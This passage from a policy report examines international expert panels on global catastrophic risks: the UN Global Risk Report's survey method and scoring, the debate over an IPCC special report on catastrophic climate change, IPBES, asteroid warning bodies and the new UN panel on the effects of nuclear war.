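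Bressler agreed that countries should write their own assessments but saw no conflict between national and international ones. The United States produced a National Climate Assessment alongside the IPCC's reports, and often the same scientists worked on both. Bressler also didn't think the IPCC had done much to polarise climate politics. If anything, it had helped by establishing basic facts that were hard to dispute. Speakers who oppose climate action often make a point of saying they accept the IPCC's main findings, so as not to seem unreasonable.

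The reader replied that this missed the point, because populists can attack an international scientific body for what it represents even if it has done nothing wrong. The concern was about founding a similar institution now. Another participant described the IPCC as a victim of polarisation and thought that opponents would have fought climate policy just as hard without it. The discussion also covered IPBES, a similarly structured biodiversity panel founded in 2012 that has caused little controversy. The reader dismissed this example because hardly anyone in the United States treats biodiversity as a national political issue.

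Later events partly support the reader's view. The United States has withdrawn from the IPCC, which has put the panel's budget under heavy pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). This is good evidence that a scientific panel can suffer when its subject becomes divisive. It doesn't show that the panel made the subject divisive, and nobody can observe what climate politics would have looked like without an IPCC.

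The risk probably differs between hazards. Few people have strong political feelings about asteroids or supervolcanoes, so those subjects may be as safe as biodiversity, but pandemics and AI already divide voters and governments. If one panel covered all of them, a government that left in anger over a report on pandemics would also stop contributing to the work on supervolcanoes.

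## The UN Global Risk Report

No government has taken up Bressler and Alstott's design, but the UN has published two editions of its own report on global risks, for 2024 and 2026. Both are based on perception surveys. The Secretary-General's original proposal was more ambitious.

### From expert network to questionnaire

Guterres proposed the report in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). He wrote that humanity has been able to cause its own extinction since the start of the nuclear age, and that new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals have since created other ways for a global catastrophe to happen. He wanted a better definition of catastrophic and existential risks, but didn't want governments to wait for one before acting.

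The UN would draw on "a network of the best thinkers and data", inside and outside the organisation, and present its report to member states every five years. A new Futures Lab and existing exercises, such as the International Monetary Fund's annual search for early signs of economic trouble, would support the work. The proposal did not mention an opinion survey or call for a scientific panel, although Guterres praised the IPCC elsewhere in the document for keeping international cooperation grounded in evidence.

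The five-year interval drew doubts almost at once. Tørres and de Langen (2021) quickly reviewed the proposals for New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In that review, *Our Common Agenda*, they were sceptical that such an infrequent report would be useful in practice, but thought it would be progress if the UN built up a dedicated capacity for this kind of analysis.

In November 2021 the General Assembly asked its president to lead a follow-up to *Our Common Agenda*. Five rounds of consultations followed, starting in February 2022. According to the president's closing speech, published by the United Nations (2022), they included ten panel discussions and more than 350 statements from member states and observers. The consultations covered all of Guterres's proposals, so the number of statements doesn't indicate how many governments had views on the risk report.

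*Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022) describes a study carried out for Guterres's office by the Millennium Project, a futures research network. The study used a "real-time Delphi", an online questionnaire in which participants can see each other's answers and revise their own. The 189 participants came from 54 countries, and about half had 20 or more years of experience in foresight or related work. Nearly 40% considered the risk report very critical to improving global foresight.

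They wanted an edition every one or two years that would bring together the findings of other major reports, including the IPCC's. Some also wanted the report to present a range of scientifically based views, explain where they agreed and disagreed, and invite rebuttals. Another suggestion was a UN office for existential risks that would contribute to the report. This would have made the report much more like a scientific assessment.

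The UN followed their advice on timing more than their advice on content. It ran its first survey in early 2024 and published the results in July 2025, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows UN policy. By then the answers were more than a year old, and Guterres acknowledged in the preface that circumstances had changed. The second edition came out on 15 September 2026, only 14 months after the first.

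### How the first survey worked

The United Nations (2024) compiled a list of over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. Researchers at the Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver then defined each risk, reviewed the literature on it, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and analysed its potential impact. More than 20 specialists from across the UN system reviewed a shorter list, and senior officials approved the final 28 risks.

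The Pardee Center's work was itself a small scientific assessment, but the UN used it only to choose which risks to ask about. The published report contains none of the Center's likelihood estimates.

The survey ran online from February to May 2024. Respondents rated how likely each of the 28 risks was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") through 4 ("neither likely nor unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). They also rated each risk's severity, from 1 (no impact at all) to 7 (an extremely severe impact), and chose the period in which they expected the harm to occur.

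Each respondent then received five of the risks at random and rated how well multilateral institutions could identify them, reduce their likelihood and limit the damage. The preparedness score was the average of these three ratings.

The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. It discarded 511 because the respondents had answered too few questions and 144 because they had not consented to take part. The other 20 were duplicates or did not fit clearly into one respondent group.

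The UN approached governments, civil society organisations, companies, risk specialists and its own staff, so the respondents were not a random sample of the world's population or of its experts. Risk specialists and academics made up 39.2% of the final sample, and civil society organisations another 34.8%. Member states were limited to one response each and the final sample included 83, so 110 of the UN's 193 members gave no usable answer.

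Europe and Northern America supplied 46.3% of the responses, although only about one in seven people live there. Central and Southern Asia, with about a quarter of the world's population, supplied 7.1%. Sub-Saharan Africa was much better represented, with 19.7%, far more than African authors' share of the research on existential and global catastrophic risk.

### Results of the 2024 survey

The UN combined the ratings for likelihood and severity into a single "importance" score. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, followed by large-scale pollution, then misinformation and disinformation. Weapons of mass destruction came 16th, just below a global financial crisis. Space-based events, which include asteroid impacts, came last.

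The table shows where the main hazards for a panel on global catastrophic risks would fit among the survey's categories.

| Hazard | Survey category | Importance rank (of 28) | Importance score | Preparedness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Climate change inaction | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Supervolcanoes | Natural hazard risks | 4 | 35.0 | 4.4 |
| Nuclear war | Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 |
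| Nuclear war | Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| Pandemics | Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| Pandemics | New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Advanced AI | AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Solar geoengineering | Geoengineering disasters | 26 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| Asteroids | Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

These categories make it hard to tell what respondents thought about catastrophes. Supervolcanoes share a category with earthquakes and extreme weather, which probably explains their high rank. Nuclear war could fit two categories. The UN's definition of weapons of mass destruction lists types of weapon without mentioning their use, so respondents may have been thinking of anything from a test explosion to a nuclear exchange. For AI, the UN's examples of harm were inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation.

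The UN defined a global risk as one with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet", without giving a number of deaths. Guterres had written about extinction and existential risks in 2021, but neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the 2024 report.

The exact ranks also deserve little trust. One more point would have moved weapons of mass destruction from 16th place into a tie with new pandemics for 12th. The UN published no margins of error, so readers can't tell which differences are meaningful.

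Small differences in scores mattered because the UN identified 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", important risks for which institutions were poorly prepared, as a guide to setting priorities. Biorisks made the list, but large-scale war and weapons of mass destruction did not. War scored slightly higher than biorisks for importance, and both scored 4.3 for preparedness, so a difference hidden by rounding presumably kept war off the list.

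The preparedness scores are opinions too. Respondents thought multilateral institutions were worse at identifying space-based events than at identifying any other risk. But Rhodes and Kemp found that asteroids already have international bodies devoted to them. Respondents may have been thinking of solar storms, which are in the same category, or they may not have known about the asteroid bodies. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

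The UN also included four short scenarios of the world up to 2050, ranging from a collapse of international cooperation to a much stronger UN system. In the worst one, countries abandon their climate commitments, major ice shelves collapse, and floods and famine drive many people from their homes. The UN said these were not predictions. Its team used a computer model from the University of Denver to make the scenarios more robust, but left the modelling results out of the published summaries.

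### The 2026 edition

For the second edition, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. News reports focused on large-scale war and sometimes confused one ranking with another. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), reprinted from the UN's news service, first places war at the top of respondents' fears but later reports that they still rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk. The UN's summary of the results confirms the rating for climate inaction.

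*Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (Xinhua, 2026) explains that war's most widely reported result, a rise of 16 places, was in the ranking for imminence. War was already 10th in the ranking for importance in 2024, so it could not have risen 16 places there.

Among respondents, 36% expected large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven years. According to allAfrica, the question was when war might affect a significant share of humanity, which isn't the same as when a new war would start. Under the 2024 definition, a large-scale war could also take place within a single country, so these figures are not a forecast of a world war.

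The 36% figure has no equivalent in the first edition, because respondents in 2024 could choose "currently occurring" or "in 1-7 years" but had no separate option for the next year. Any change in the options could explain part of war's rise, as could a different mix of respondents.

Still, concern about war grew. It was the only risk in the top six for importance, imminence, connections to other risks and lack of preparedness. Weapons of mass destruction entered the top ten in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. Concern about AI also rose sharply, and respondents thought the multilateral system was least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua reports that AI ranked 24th out of 28 for preparedness.

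The risks that fell reveal more about the method. Biorisks and new pandemics fell the most in perceived importance, and both dropped out of the top ten in every region. The UN attributes this to a shift in attention in the six years since Covid-19. It is hard to think of a scientific discovery between 2024 and 2026 that would have justified such a fall.

The UN Global Risk Report similarly warns that the environmental risks that fell in its rankings have become less visible but not necessarily less dangerous, and that issues with less attention often lose funding. A government that used the rankings to set its budget could make this worse by cutting its preparations for pandemics as memories of the last pandemic faded.

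### Why rare catastrophes score badly

The UN describes importance as a compound of likelihood and severity but does not give the formula. It almost certainly multiplied the two ratings. The top score in 2024 was 37.2, but two seven-point ratings add up to at most 14 and average at most 7. Multiplying them gives a maximum of 49, and a risk rated about 6.1 on both would score 37.2.

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill gives its expected death toll. But ratings from 1 to 7 are only positions on a scale, so multiplying them doesn't give a meaningful quantity. An unlikely event that could cause human extinction might get 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity, for a score of 14, while a chronic problem with a 6 on both scales would score 36.

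Suppose the rare event had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people by 2050, and the chronic problem had a 90% chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll would be 80 million deaths for the rare event and 9 million for the chronic problem. The rare event is almost nine times worse by this measure, but the UN's method would score the chronic problem as more than twice as important.

The severity scale causes much of the distortion. A war that killed 50 million people and an event that killed everyone could both get a 7, because the scale goes no higher. The likelihood scale uses words without percentages, so one respondent might give a 2 to a one-in-twenty chance and another to a one-in-a-million chance.

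As a result, a rare catastrophe cannot reach the top of the ranking, because even with the maximum severity rating it would need a likelihood rating above 5 to match the score of 37.2 for inaction on climate change. An extinction-level event with a likelihood rating of 2 would have scored well below the lowest-ranked risk in 2024. The low rank of space-based events is therefore poor evidence that governments should ignore asteroids.

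A different formula could reduce this problem, and better ways to compare hazards exist, but the ratings would still come without reasons. Nobody can check an average of 1,111 opinions against cited studies, as specialists can with a scientific assessment. An average also hides disagreement. A likelihood of 4 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the respondents chose 1 and the other half chose 7.

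### The case for measuring perceptions

The United Nations accepts that technical assessments are important, but it measures perceptions because they influence what governments and other institutions do. Perceptions reflect what people value, help to set priorities and determine whether a policy will have support.

This is a good reason to run a survey, because officials who have stopped worrying about pandemics are unlikely to spend much on preventing one, whatever the scientific evidence shows. The survey also asked what stood in the way of managing global risks. The most frequent answers in 2024 were weak governance or coordination and a lack of political consensus. Diplomats and UN staff deal with both problems regularly, so their opinions on them are useful evidence.

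But the World Economic Forum already ran a similar survey. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) was the 21st in an annual series and drew on the views of more than 1,300 experts. The Forum's respondents rate the likely impact of each risk over one, two and ten years, whereas the UN asked for separate ratings of likelihood and severity up to 2050. The UN also invites an official response from every member state and asks how well prepared multilateral institutions are. These are worthwhile additions, but neither survey is designed to establish how likely a nuclear war is or how many people would survive one.

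Guterres's original plan could have provided some of that evidence. Opinions about a risk are most useful alongside a careful estimate of the risk itself, because comparing the two shows which dangers people underrate. For the first edition, the UN already had the Pardee Center's estimates of how likely each risk was by 2050 and could have published them next to the survey results.

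## The call for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. The report would cost governments little beyond authors' travel, another round of review and another approval meeting. Critics of the paper mostly agreed that catastrophic outcomes deserve study, but doubted that scientists had neglected them.

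### The argument of *Climate Endgame*

The paper's eleven authors define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100. They chose 3°C partly because it is well above agreed international targets, and partly because impacts become much harder to predict beyond it. They define a global catastrophe separately, as the loss of a quarter of humanity. Warming of 3°C might not cause a loss on that scale, but they think less warming could.

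The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" gives four reasons to take the possibility of catastrophic climate change seriously. First, climate change contributed to the collapse of some past societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions. Second, it could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. Third, it could strain many systems at once until they fail together. One study projects that in the four main maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Fourth, a damaged climate could make it much harder for survivors to recover from an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

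Under the proposed research agenda, climate scientists would study the long-term states that the planet could reach under extreme warming, including irreversible loss of ice sheets. Health researchers would estimate how many people could die from famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. An earlier review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189, or 9%, discussed extreme impacts or wider crises in any depth. Social scientists would study what makes societies fragile and how one crisis leads to another.

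The last part of the agenda would combine this work in "integrated catastrophe assessments", which would also consider other dangers, such as new weapons and large volcanic eruptions. Researchers could agree on a set of standard disaster scenarios and run them through existing models of trade or finance to see where shortages would appear. This part of the agenda is the closest to what a panel on all global catastrophic risks would do.

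By 2022 the IPCC had published 14 special reports, none of them on extreme or catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues hoped that a report on the subject would have the same effect as the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which prompted new research and alarmed the public.

The IPCC only assesses existing research, and Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that its authors had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to work with, so a special report written soon might mostly list gaps in the research. The 1.5°C report is an encouraging precedent, but climate scientists could answer many of its questions by running their existing models at a lower temperature, and they have no equivalent model of how societies collapse.

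### How governments choose a special report

A special report assesses a single topic and often draws on all three IPCC working groups. It goes through the same expert review and government approval as a main report. Governments and UN bodies can propose topics, and the member governments decide by consensus.

The time from proposal to publication differs widely between two reports from the last round of proposals. According to an IPCC (2016) paper, member states proposed reports on cities and on mountains in late 2015. That December, the countries in the UN climate convention invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on 1.5°C of warming, and it did. Blueprint (2024), a Nigerian newspaper, reports that governments agreed to the cities report in April 2016, but for the seventh assessment cycle, which did not begin until 2023. The cities report is due in March 2027, more than eleven years after it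 was proposed.

Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a request from climate negotiators is the quickest way to get a special report. Supporters of a report on catastrophic climate change would therefore benefit from lobbying the annual climate summits as well as the IPCC.

### Counting mentions of warming

Florian Jehn and several co-authors, including Kemp, counted how often IPCC reports mention high levels of warming to test whether the panel neglects them. Their first study, in 2021, found that reports from 2013 to 2019 focused disproportionately on warming of 1.5°C to 2°C. The second, in 2022, covered the IPCC's main, special, supplementary and synthesis reports up to 11 April of that year.

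For the second study, Jehn and colleagues used software to extract every temperature in degrees Celsius, about 11,000 mentions, and excluded reports with ten or fewer. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The fifth shifted strongly towards 2°C, and the sixth went further, with only 14% of its mentions above 2°C and 49% at 1.5°C. Removing the special report on 1.5°C lowered that last share only to 45%. They contrasted this with an estimate that the world was heading for 2.1°C to 3.9°C of warming by 2100.

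Some mentions of these temperatures had nothing to do with global warming, so the team checked a random sample of 60 mentions of each temperature. Up to 4°C, about 70–90% of mentions were relevant. Above 4°C, only 10–40% were, and many of the rest concerned local temperatures. The IPCC therefore covers very high warming even less than the raw count indicates.

But counting mentions is a crude way to measure attention. A sentence about policies to keep warming below 1.5°C counts as much as a sentence about what 4°C would do to harvests. Jehn and colleagues attribute much of the shift to the Paris Agreement's targets. The shift began in the fifth assessment, before that agreement, but governments had already adopted a 2°C goal in 2010. The count clearly shows that IPCC reports discuss the targets a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that they neglect the consequences of missing them.

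### The dispute over extreme scenarios

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting scenarios instead of temperatures. Climate modellers use scenarios to describe how emissions might develop over the century. Burgess and colleagues pointed out that the highest one, known as RCP8.5 and later as SSP5-8.5, made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on impacts. They considered this scenario implausible and saw a risk that more work on catastrophe would crowd out research on more likely futures.

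Both counts can be correct. A study of harvests in 2050 under SSP5-8.5 uses an extreme scenario but describes a world that has warmed by only a little over 2°C. The IPCC may have reviewed many studies based on very high emissions and still found little about life in a world 4°C warmer.

Burgess and his co-authors also objected to SSP3-7.0, a scenario with somewhat lower emissions that assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. *Climate Endgame* used this scenario to project that around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. If emissions stay well below that scenario, the number should be smaller.

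Burgess and colleagues suggested SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario, for which the IPCC gives a warming range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C by 2100. They cited projections that warming in this range would reduce global economic output in 2100 by about 2% to 15%. Even under a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person would more than double in most countries. They still thought researchers should explore unlikely global catastrophes at these temperatures.

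In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) conceded that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 appeared unlikely. But they argued that temperatures could still reach the levels projected for those scenarios if the planet responded more strongly than expected or if emissions continued for longer. They also put little trust in economic models of climate damage, which have well-known flaws.

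Their most important point was that high warming is not the same as catastrophe, which could also result from moderate warming if the impacts were unusually bad, societies were fragile or people responded badly. They listed five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and human responses. They calculated that if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be 5%.

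The multiplication is right, since 0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.951. But the 99% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that a bad result in any one layer causes a catastrophe. High emissions kill few people directly unless damaging impacts follow. If a catastrophe required all five layers to go wrong independently, the same figures would give a chance of one in ten billion. The real chance is presumably between these extremes, and the layers affect each other, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge. The example usefully shows that emissions aren't the only thing that matters, but 5% isn't a sound estimate of the risk.

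### Would the research itself do harm?

Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to bad policy. In the 1960s and 1970s, exaggerated predictions of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. They cited an international survey of young people in which 45% said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022), Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga supported research on catastrophe but feared that it could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage people from acting.

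Kemp and colleagues replied to Burgess's group that research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause, had strengthened the movement for disarmament. Their earlier paper, *Climate Endgame*, had already suggested that ordinary citizens should deliberate on the findings, and had noted that studies comparing hopeful and frightening messages give mixed results. These concerns are good reasons to word a special report carefully and present worst cases alongside likelier ones, but they don't justify leaving governments without the information.

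### Emissions projections since 2022

The criticism of the highest emissions scenarios has gained support. The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project, an international group of researchers, has designed a new set of scenarios for the next generation of climate models and left out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. The group now considers such emissions implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions trends.

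The change quickly became political. Carbon Brief's *IPCC Archives* list a factcheck, dated 19 May 2026, of false claims by President Trump about the IPCC and RCP8.5. The next day, the IPCC corrected reports that had attributed the new scenario paper to it. It explained that it does not own any of the scenarios and had used SSP5-8.5 as the most extreme of five in its last assessment. IPCC authors will consider the new scenarios in the seventh assessment. A special report on catastrophic climate change would attract even more of this scrutiny, so it would need to distinguish worst cases clearly from forecasts.

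Catastrophic climate change remains a relevant subject even under lower emissions scenarios. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* for 2025 projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. The 2.8°C figure is a central estimate, so actual warming could easily exceed the 3°C that Kemp and colleagues call extreme.

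How bad climate change could be depends heavily on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the IPCC has narrowed its likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which suggests a lower chance of the most extreme outcomes, but that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks remain very uncertain. The evidence so far supports Burgess and colleagues on emissions, though it also supports Kemp and colleagues' point that emissions alone don't determine the severity of climate change.

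### What the IPCC decided

Kemp and colleagues suggested widening an existing proposal for a special report on tipping points so that it covered all the main aspects of catastrophic climate change. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly.

In October 2023 the IPCC asked governments what they wanted from the seventh cycle. According to an IPCC (2024) paper, many of them raised tipping points and "low-likelihood, high-impact" events. Eighteen countries asked for a special report on topics related to tipping points. The Third World Network (2024), which follows the negotiations on behalf of developing countries, reports that the IPCC's secretariat sorted the suggestions for special reports into four groups: irreversible impacts and tipping points, temporarily exceeding a warming level, sustainable development, and adaptation.

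Governments rejected all four groups of topics in Istanbul in January 2024. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) lists the cities report as the only special report in the agreed plan, alongside the main reports and some technical guidance. Three of the rejected groups were less alarming than the one on catastrophe, so governments were not specifically rejecting research on catastrophe. Any additional report would also have competed with the main reports for authors and meeting time.

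The proposal for a report on tipping points was narrower than the one in *Climate Endgame*, which defines a global catastrophe as something that happens within years or decades. Some tipping points unfold much more slowly. The IPCC has found that warming of between 2°C and 3°C would melt the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets almost completely, but over several thousand years. A report on tipping points could therefore have covered ice sheets at length and famine or the breakdown of states only briefly.

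An IPCC (2025) paper proposed an expert meeting on tipping points instead, partly because specialists disagree about what the term covers. According to the paper, the topic was expected to be a key focus of the main reports. Governments agreed on the content of those reports in February 2025 (IISD, *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*). The outline for the physical science report includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events.

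This is a gain for people who want more attention to extreme outcomes, but it covers only the physical science. Cascading risks, in which one failure sets off others, fall mainly to the separate team writing about impacts and adaptation. That team would have to work out how abrupt climate change might affect food supplies, migration and conflict, possibly before the physical science chapter is final.

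Bomzan lists the four timetables that governments were considering in October 2026. They have still not chosen one.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The chapter on extreme events would appear in April or May 2028 under every option. The report on how such events could affect people would follow two to eleven months later. The synthesis report would be the first chance to combine the two.

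The IPCC could still produce a special report on catastrophic climate change in its eighth cycle, and governments could commit to one now, as they did in 2016 for a special report on cities. But the seventh cycle runs until late 2029, so the report would probably not appear until the 2030s.

### What it would leave out

The IPCC's mandate is climate change, so a special report could cover other hazards only where they involve the climate. For example, it could examine the danger of stopping solar geoengineering. Kemp and colleagues point out that if a programme to cool the planet stopped suddenly, temperatures could rise very quickly.

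Nuclear war would be only partly in scope. The special report could cover whether droughts or migration make wars more likely, but estimating the overall chance of a nuclear war would be outside its mandate. Engineered pandemics, advanced AI and asteroids would be almost entirely out of scope.

Even the research on food would be only partly useful for other disasters. Findings about grain reserves and export bans would apply to almost any global harvest failure. But crops that survive extreme heat may do badly in the cold and darkness after a supervolcanic eruption, and crops that grow in those conditions would be outside the scope of a climate report.

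## International panels that already assess a single hazard

Several hazards outside the IPCC's mandate have their own international expert bodies. Two groups under the UN watch for asteroids and plan how to deflect them, and since December 2024 governments have created scientific panels on the effects of nuclear war and on AI. The panel modeled most closely on the IPCC covers biodiversity, and governments took seven years to agree on it.

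### Biodiversity

IPBES began as a French initiative in January 2005, when President Jacques Chirac called at a conference in Paris for a body that would do for biodiversity what the IPCC did for climate change. Researchers spent about two years consulting scientists and officials on possible designs. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then brought governments together in Malaysia in 2008, Kenya in 2009 and South Korea in 2010.

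At these meetings, governments had to decide whether they wanted such a body. The Convention on Biological Diversity already had scientific advisers, so some governments saw no need for more. Many developing countries wanted help building up their own research, which a panel that only wrote reports would not provide.

In 2010, governments meeting in South Korea agreed to create the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), and that December the UN General Assembly asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to organise a founding session. When delegates met in Nairobi in 2011, they argued over whether the Assembly had already founded the body. Ninety-four governments established it in Panama City on 21 April 2012.

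IPBES has an unusual legal status. *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is an independent body outside the UN, although UNEP has helped to run its secretariat since 2013. Governments can join at any time, and four did so in 2024.

The negotiations also gave IPBES a broader mandate than the IPCC's. Besides assessing existing research, it identifies where new research is needed, helps governments choose policy tools and trains experts from countries with little research capacity. Its reports otherwise follow the IPCC's procedure, including line-by-line approval of the summaries.

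IPBES published its first assessment, on pollinators, in 2016, eleven years after Chirac's speech. Its best-known report, the 2019 global assessment, found that about a million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. Later reports have covered invasive species and the links between biodiversity, water, food and health.

Bressler and Alstott include biodiversity loss among the hazards their panel would study, but IPBES doesn't study it as a possible cause of global collapse. IPBES assessments describe how ecosystems are declining and what people lose as a result. Their projections rely mainly on scenarios, which show what would follow from particular assumptions about farming, trade or conservation, usually without estimating how likely those assumptions are to hold. A government can therefore learn from IPBES how the loss of pollinators would affect harvests, but not how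 likely a worldwide food crisis is.

IPBES took up a topic closer to catastrophic risk in 2020, when it held an expert workshop on pandemics. The participants estimated that up to 827,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds might be able to infect people. The workshop was a quick response to Covid-19, and its findings did not go through the long review and government approval that a full assessment does.

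Although biodiversity has caused little political controversy, the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving IPBES as well as the IPCC.

### Asteroids

Astronauts did much to persuade governments to work together on defence against asteroids. A UN space conference recommended better international coordination in 1999, and the UN's committee on outer space formed a team to work on it in 2001. In 2008 the Association of Space Explorers, whose members have all flown in space, proposed three bodies. One would detect dangerous asteroids and issue warnings, one would plan missions to deflect them, and one would authorise and oversee those missions.

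On 15 February 2013, while the UN committee's scientific subcommittee was discussing recommendations along these lines in Vienna, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had detected it in advance. The blast injured around 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass.

The subcommittee endorsed the recommendations at that session, and the General Assembly welcomed them without a vote in December 2013, in resolution 68/75. The recommendations provided for the first two of the bodies the astronauts had proposed. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and research institutes, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies. Both first met in early 2014, and participation in them is voluntary.

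The network produces forecasts for individual asteroids, and neither group writes large periodic assessments. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position on several nights, and computing centres in the United States and Europe calculate which orbits fit the measurements. Many orbits always fit at first, because every measurement is slightly uncertain. The probability of an impact is the share of these orbits that end in a collision with Earth, weighted by how well each one fits.

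The two groups have agreed in advance which probabilities call for action.

| Action | Minimum size | Probability of impact | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues a warning | 10 metres | Above 1% | Any |
| Governments prepare on the ground | 20 metres | Above 10% | Within 20 years |
| Space agencies plan a mission | 50 metres | Above 1% | Within 50 years |

These rules had their first serious test with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024 and estimated to be 40 to 90 metres across. The network issued a warning on 29 January 2025, after the estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 1%. The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week, new observations reduced it to less than 0.01%.

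It is normal for the estimated chance of a collision to rise and then suddenly fall, and this does not mean the first estimates were wrong. Suppose an asteroid could pass through any of 100 equally likely places on a certain day, and Earth will be in one of them. The chance of a collision is 1%. If new observations rule out 70 of the other places, the chance rises to one in 30, or 3.3%. If the next observations rule out the place where Earth will be, it drops to zero.

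An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 could destroy a city but would fall far short of any threshold for a global catastrophe. The main concern at that scale is objects more than a kilometre across. Astronomers have already found over 90% of those that pass near Earth, and none of these is known to be on course to hit it in the next century. This is a much better position than for any other hazard a general panel might cover, and it is due more to decades of telescope surveys than to the work of committees.

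Governments never created the third body the astronauts proposed, so nobody has the authority to approve a deflection. Pushing an asteroid gradually off course moves its expected point of impact across Earth's surface, so a mission that failed halfway could spare one country and endanger another. The planning group can advise on whether to take that risk, but the space-faring governments would have to decide.

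### Nuclear war

The campaign for a UN study of nuclear war came from scientists who favour disarmament. Researchers in Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security had been trying since 2015 to get the UN to carry one out, according to the programme's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025). Their opportunity came through the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose member states have a scientific advisory group. Zia Mian co-directs the Princeton programme and co-chairs that group.

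In 2023 the group recommended a global study of the effects of nuclear war in the weeks to decades afterward. According to Mian, quoted in Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the study would examine whether physical, environmental and social effects could interact and set off a cascade of humanitarian disasters.

Ireland and New Zealand took up the idea and put a resolution to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 48 countries. On 1 November 2024 the committee approved it by 144 votes to 3. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) describes how the nine nuclear-armed states voted:

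| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| For | China |
| Against | France, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Abstained | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, United States |

France and the United Kingdom reportedly urged other NATO members to vote against the resolution, but none did. Some voted for it and the rest abstained.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that had campaigned for the resolution, took the opposition as proof that certain nuclear-armed states wanted to keep the facts from the public, though the votes can't prove that. The British government said that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating and that nobody needed a panel to confirm it. This is true but misses the purpose of the study, because researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. The amount could determine whether a regional war caused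 a famine on other continents.

The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December as resolution 79/238, with 136 votes in favour, 3 against and 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). Another 25 countries did not vote. The text received eight fewer votes in favour than in November, probably because some supporters were absent on Christmas Eve, since opposition did not grow.

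These figures also show that counting abstentions could change the outcome under Bressler and Alstott's rule that 90% of delegates must approve a topic. Supporters made up 98% of the countries that voted yes or no, but only 81% when abstentions are included.

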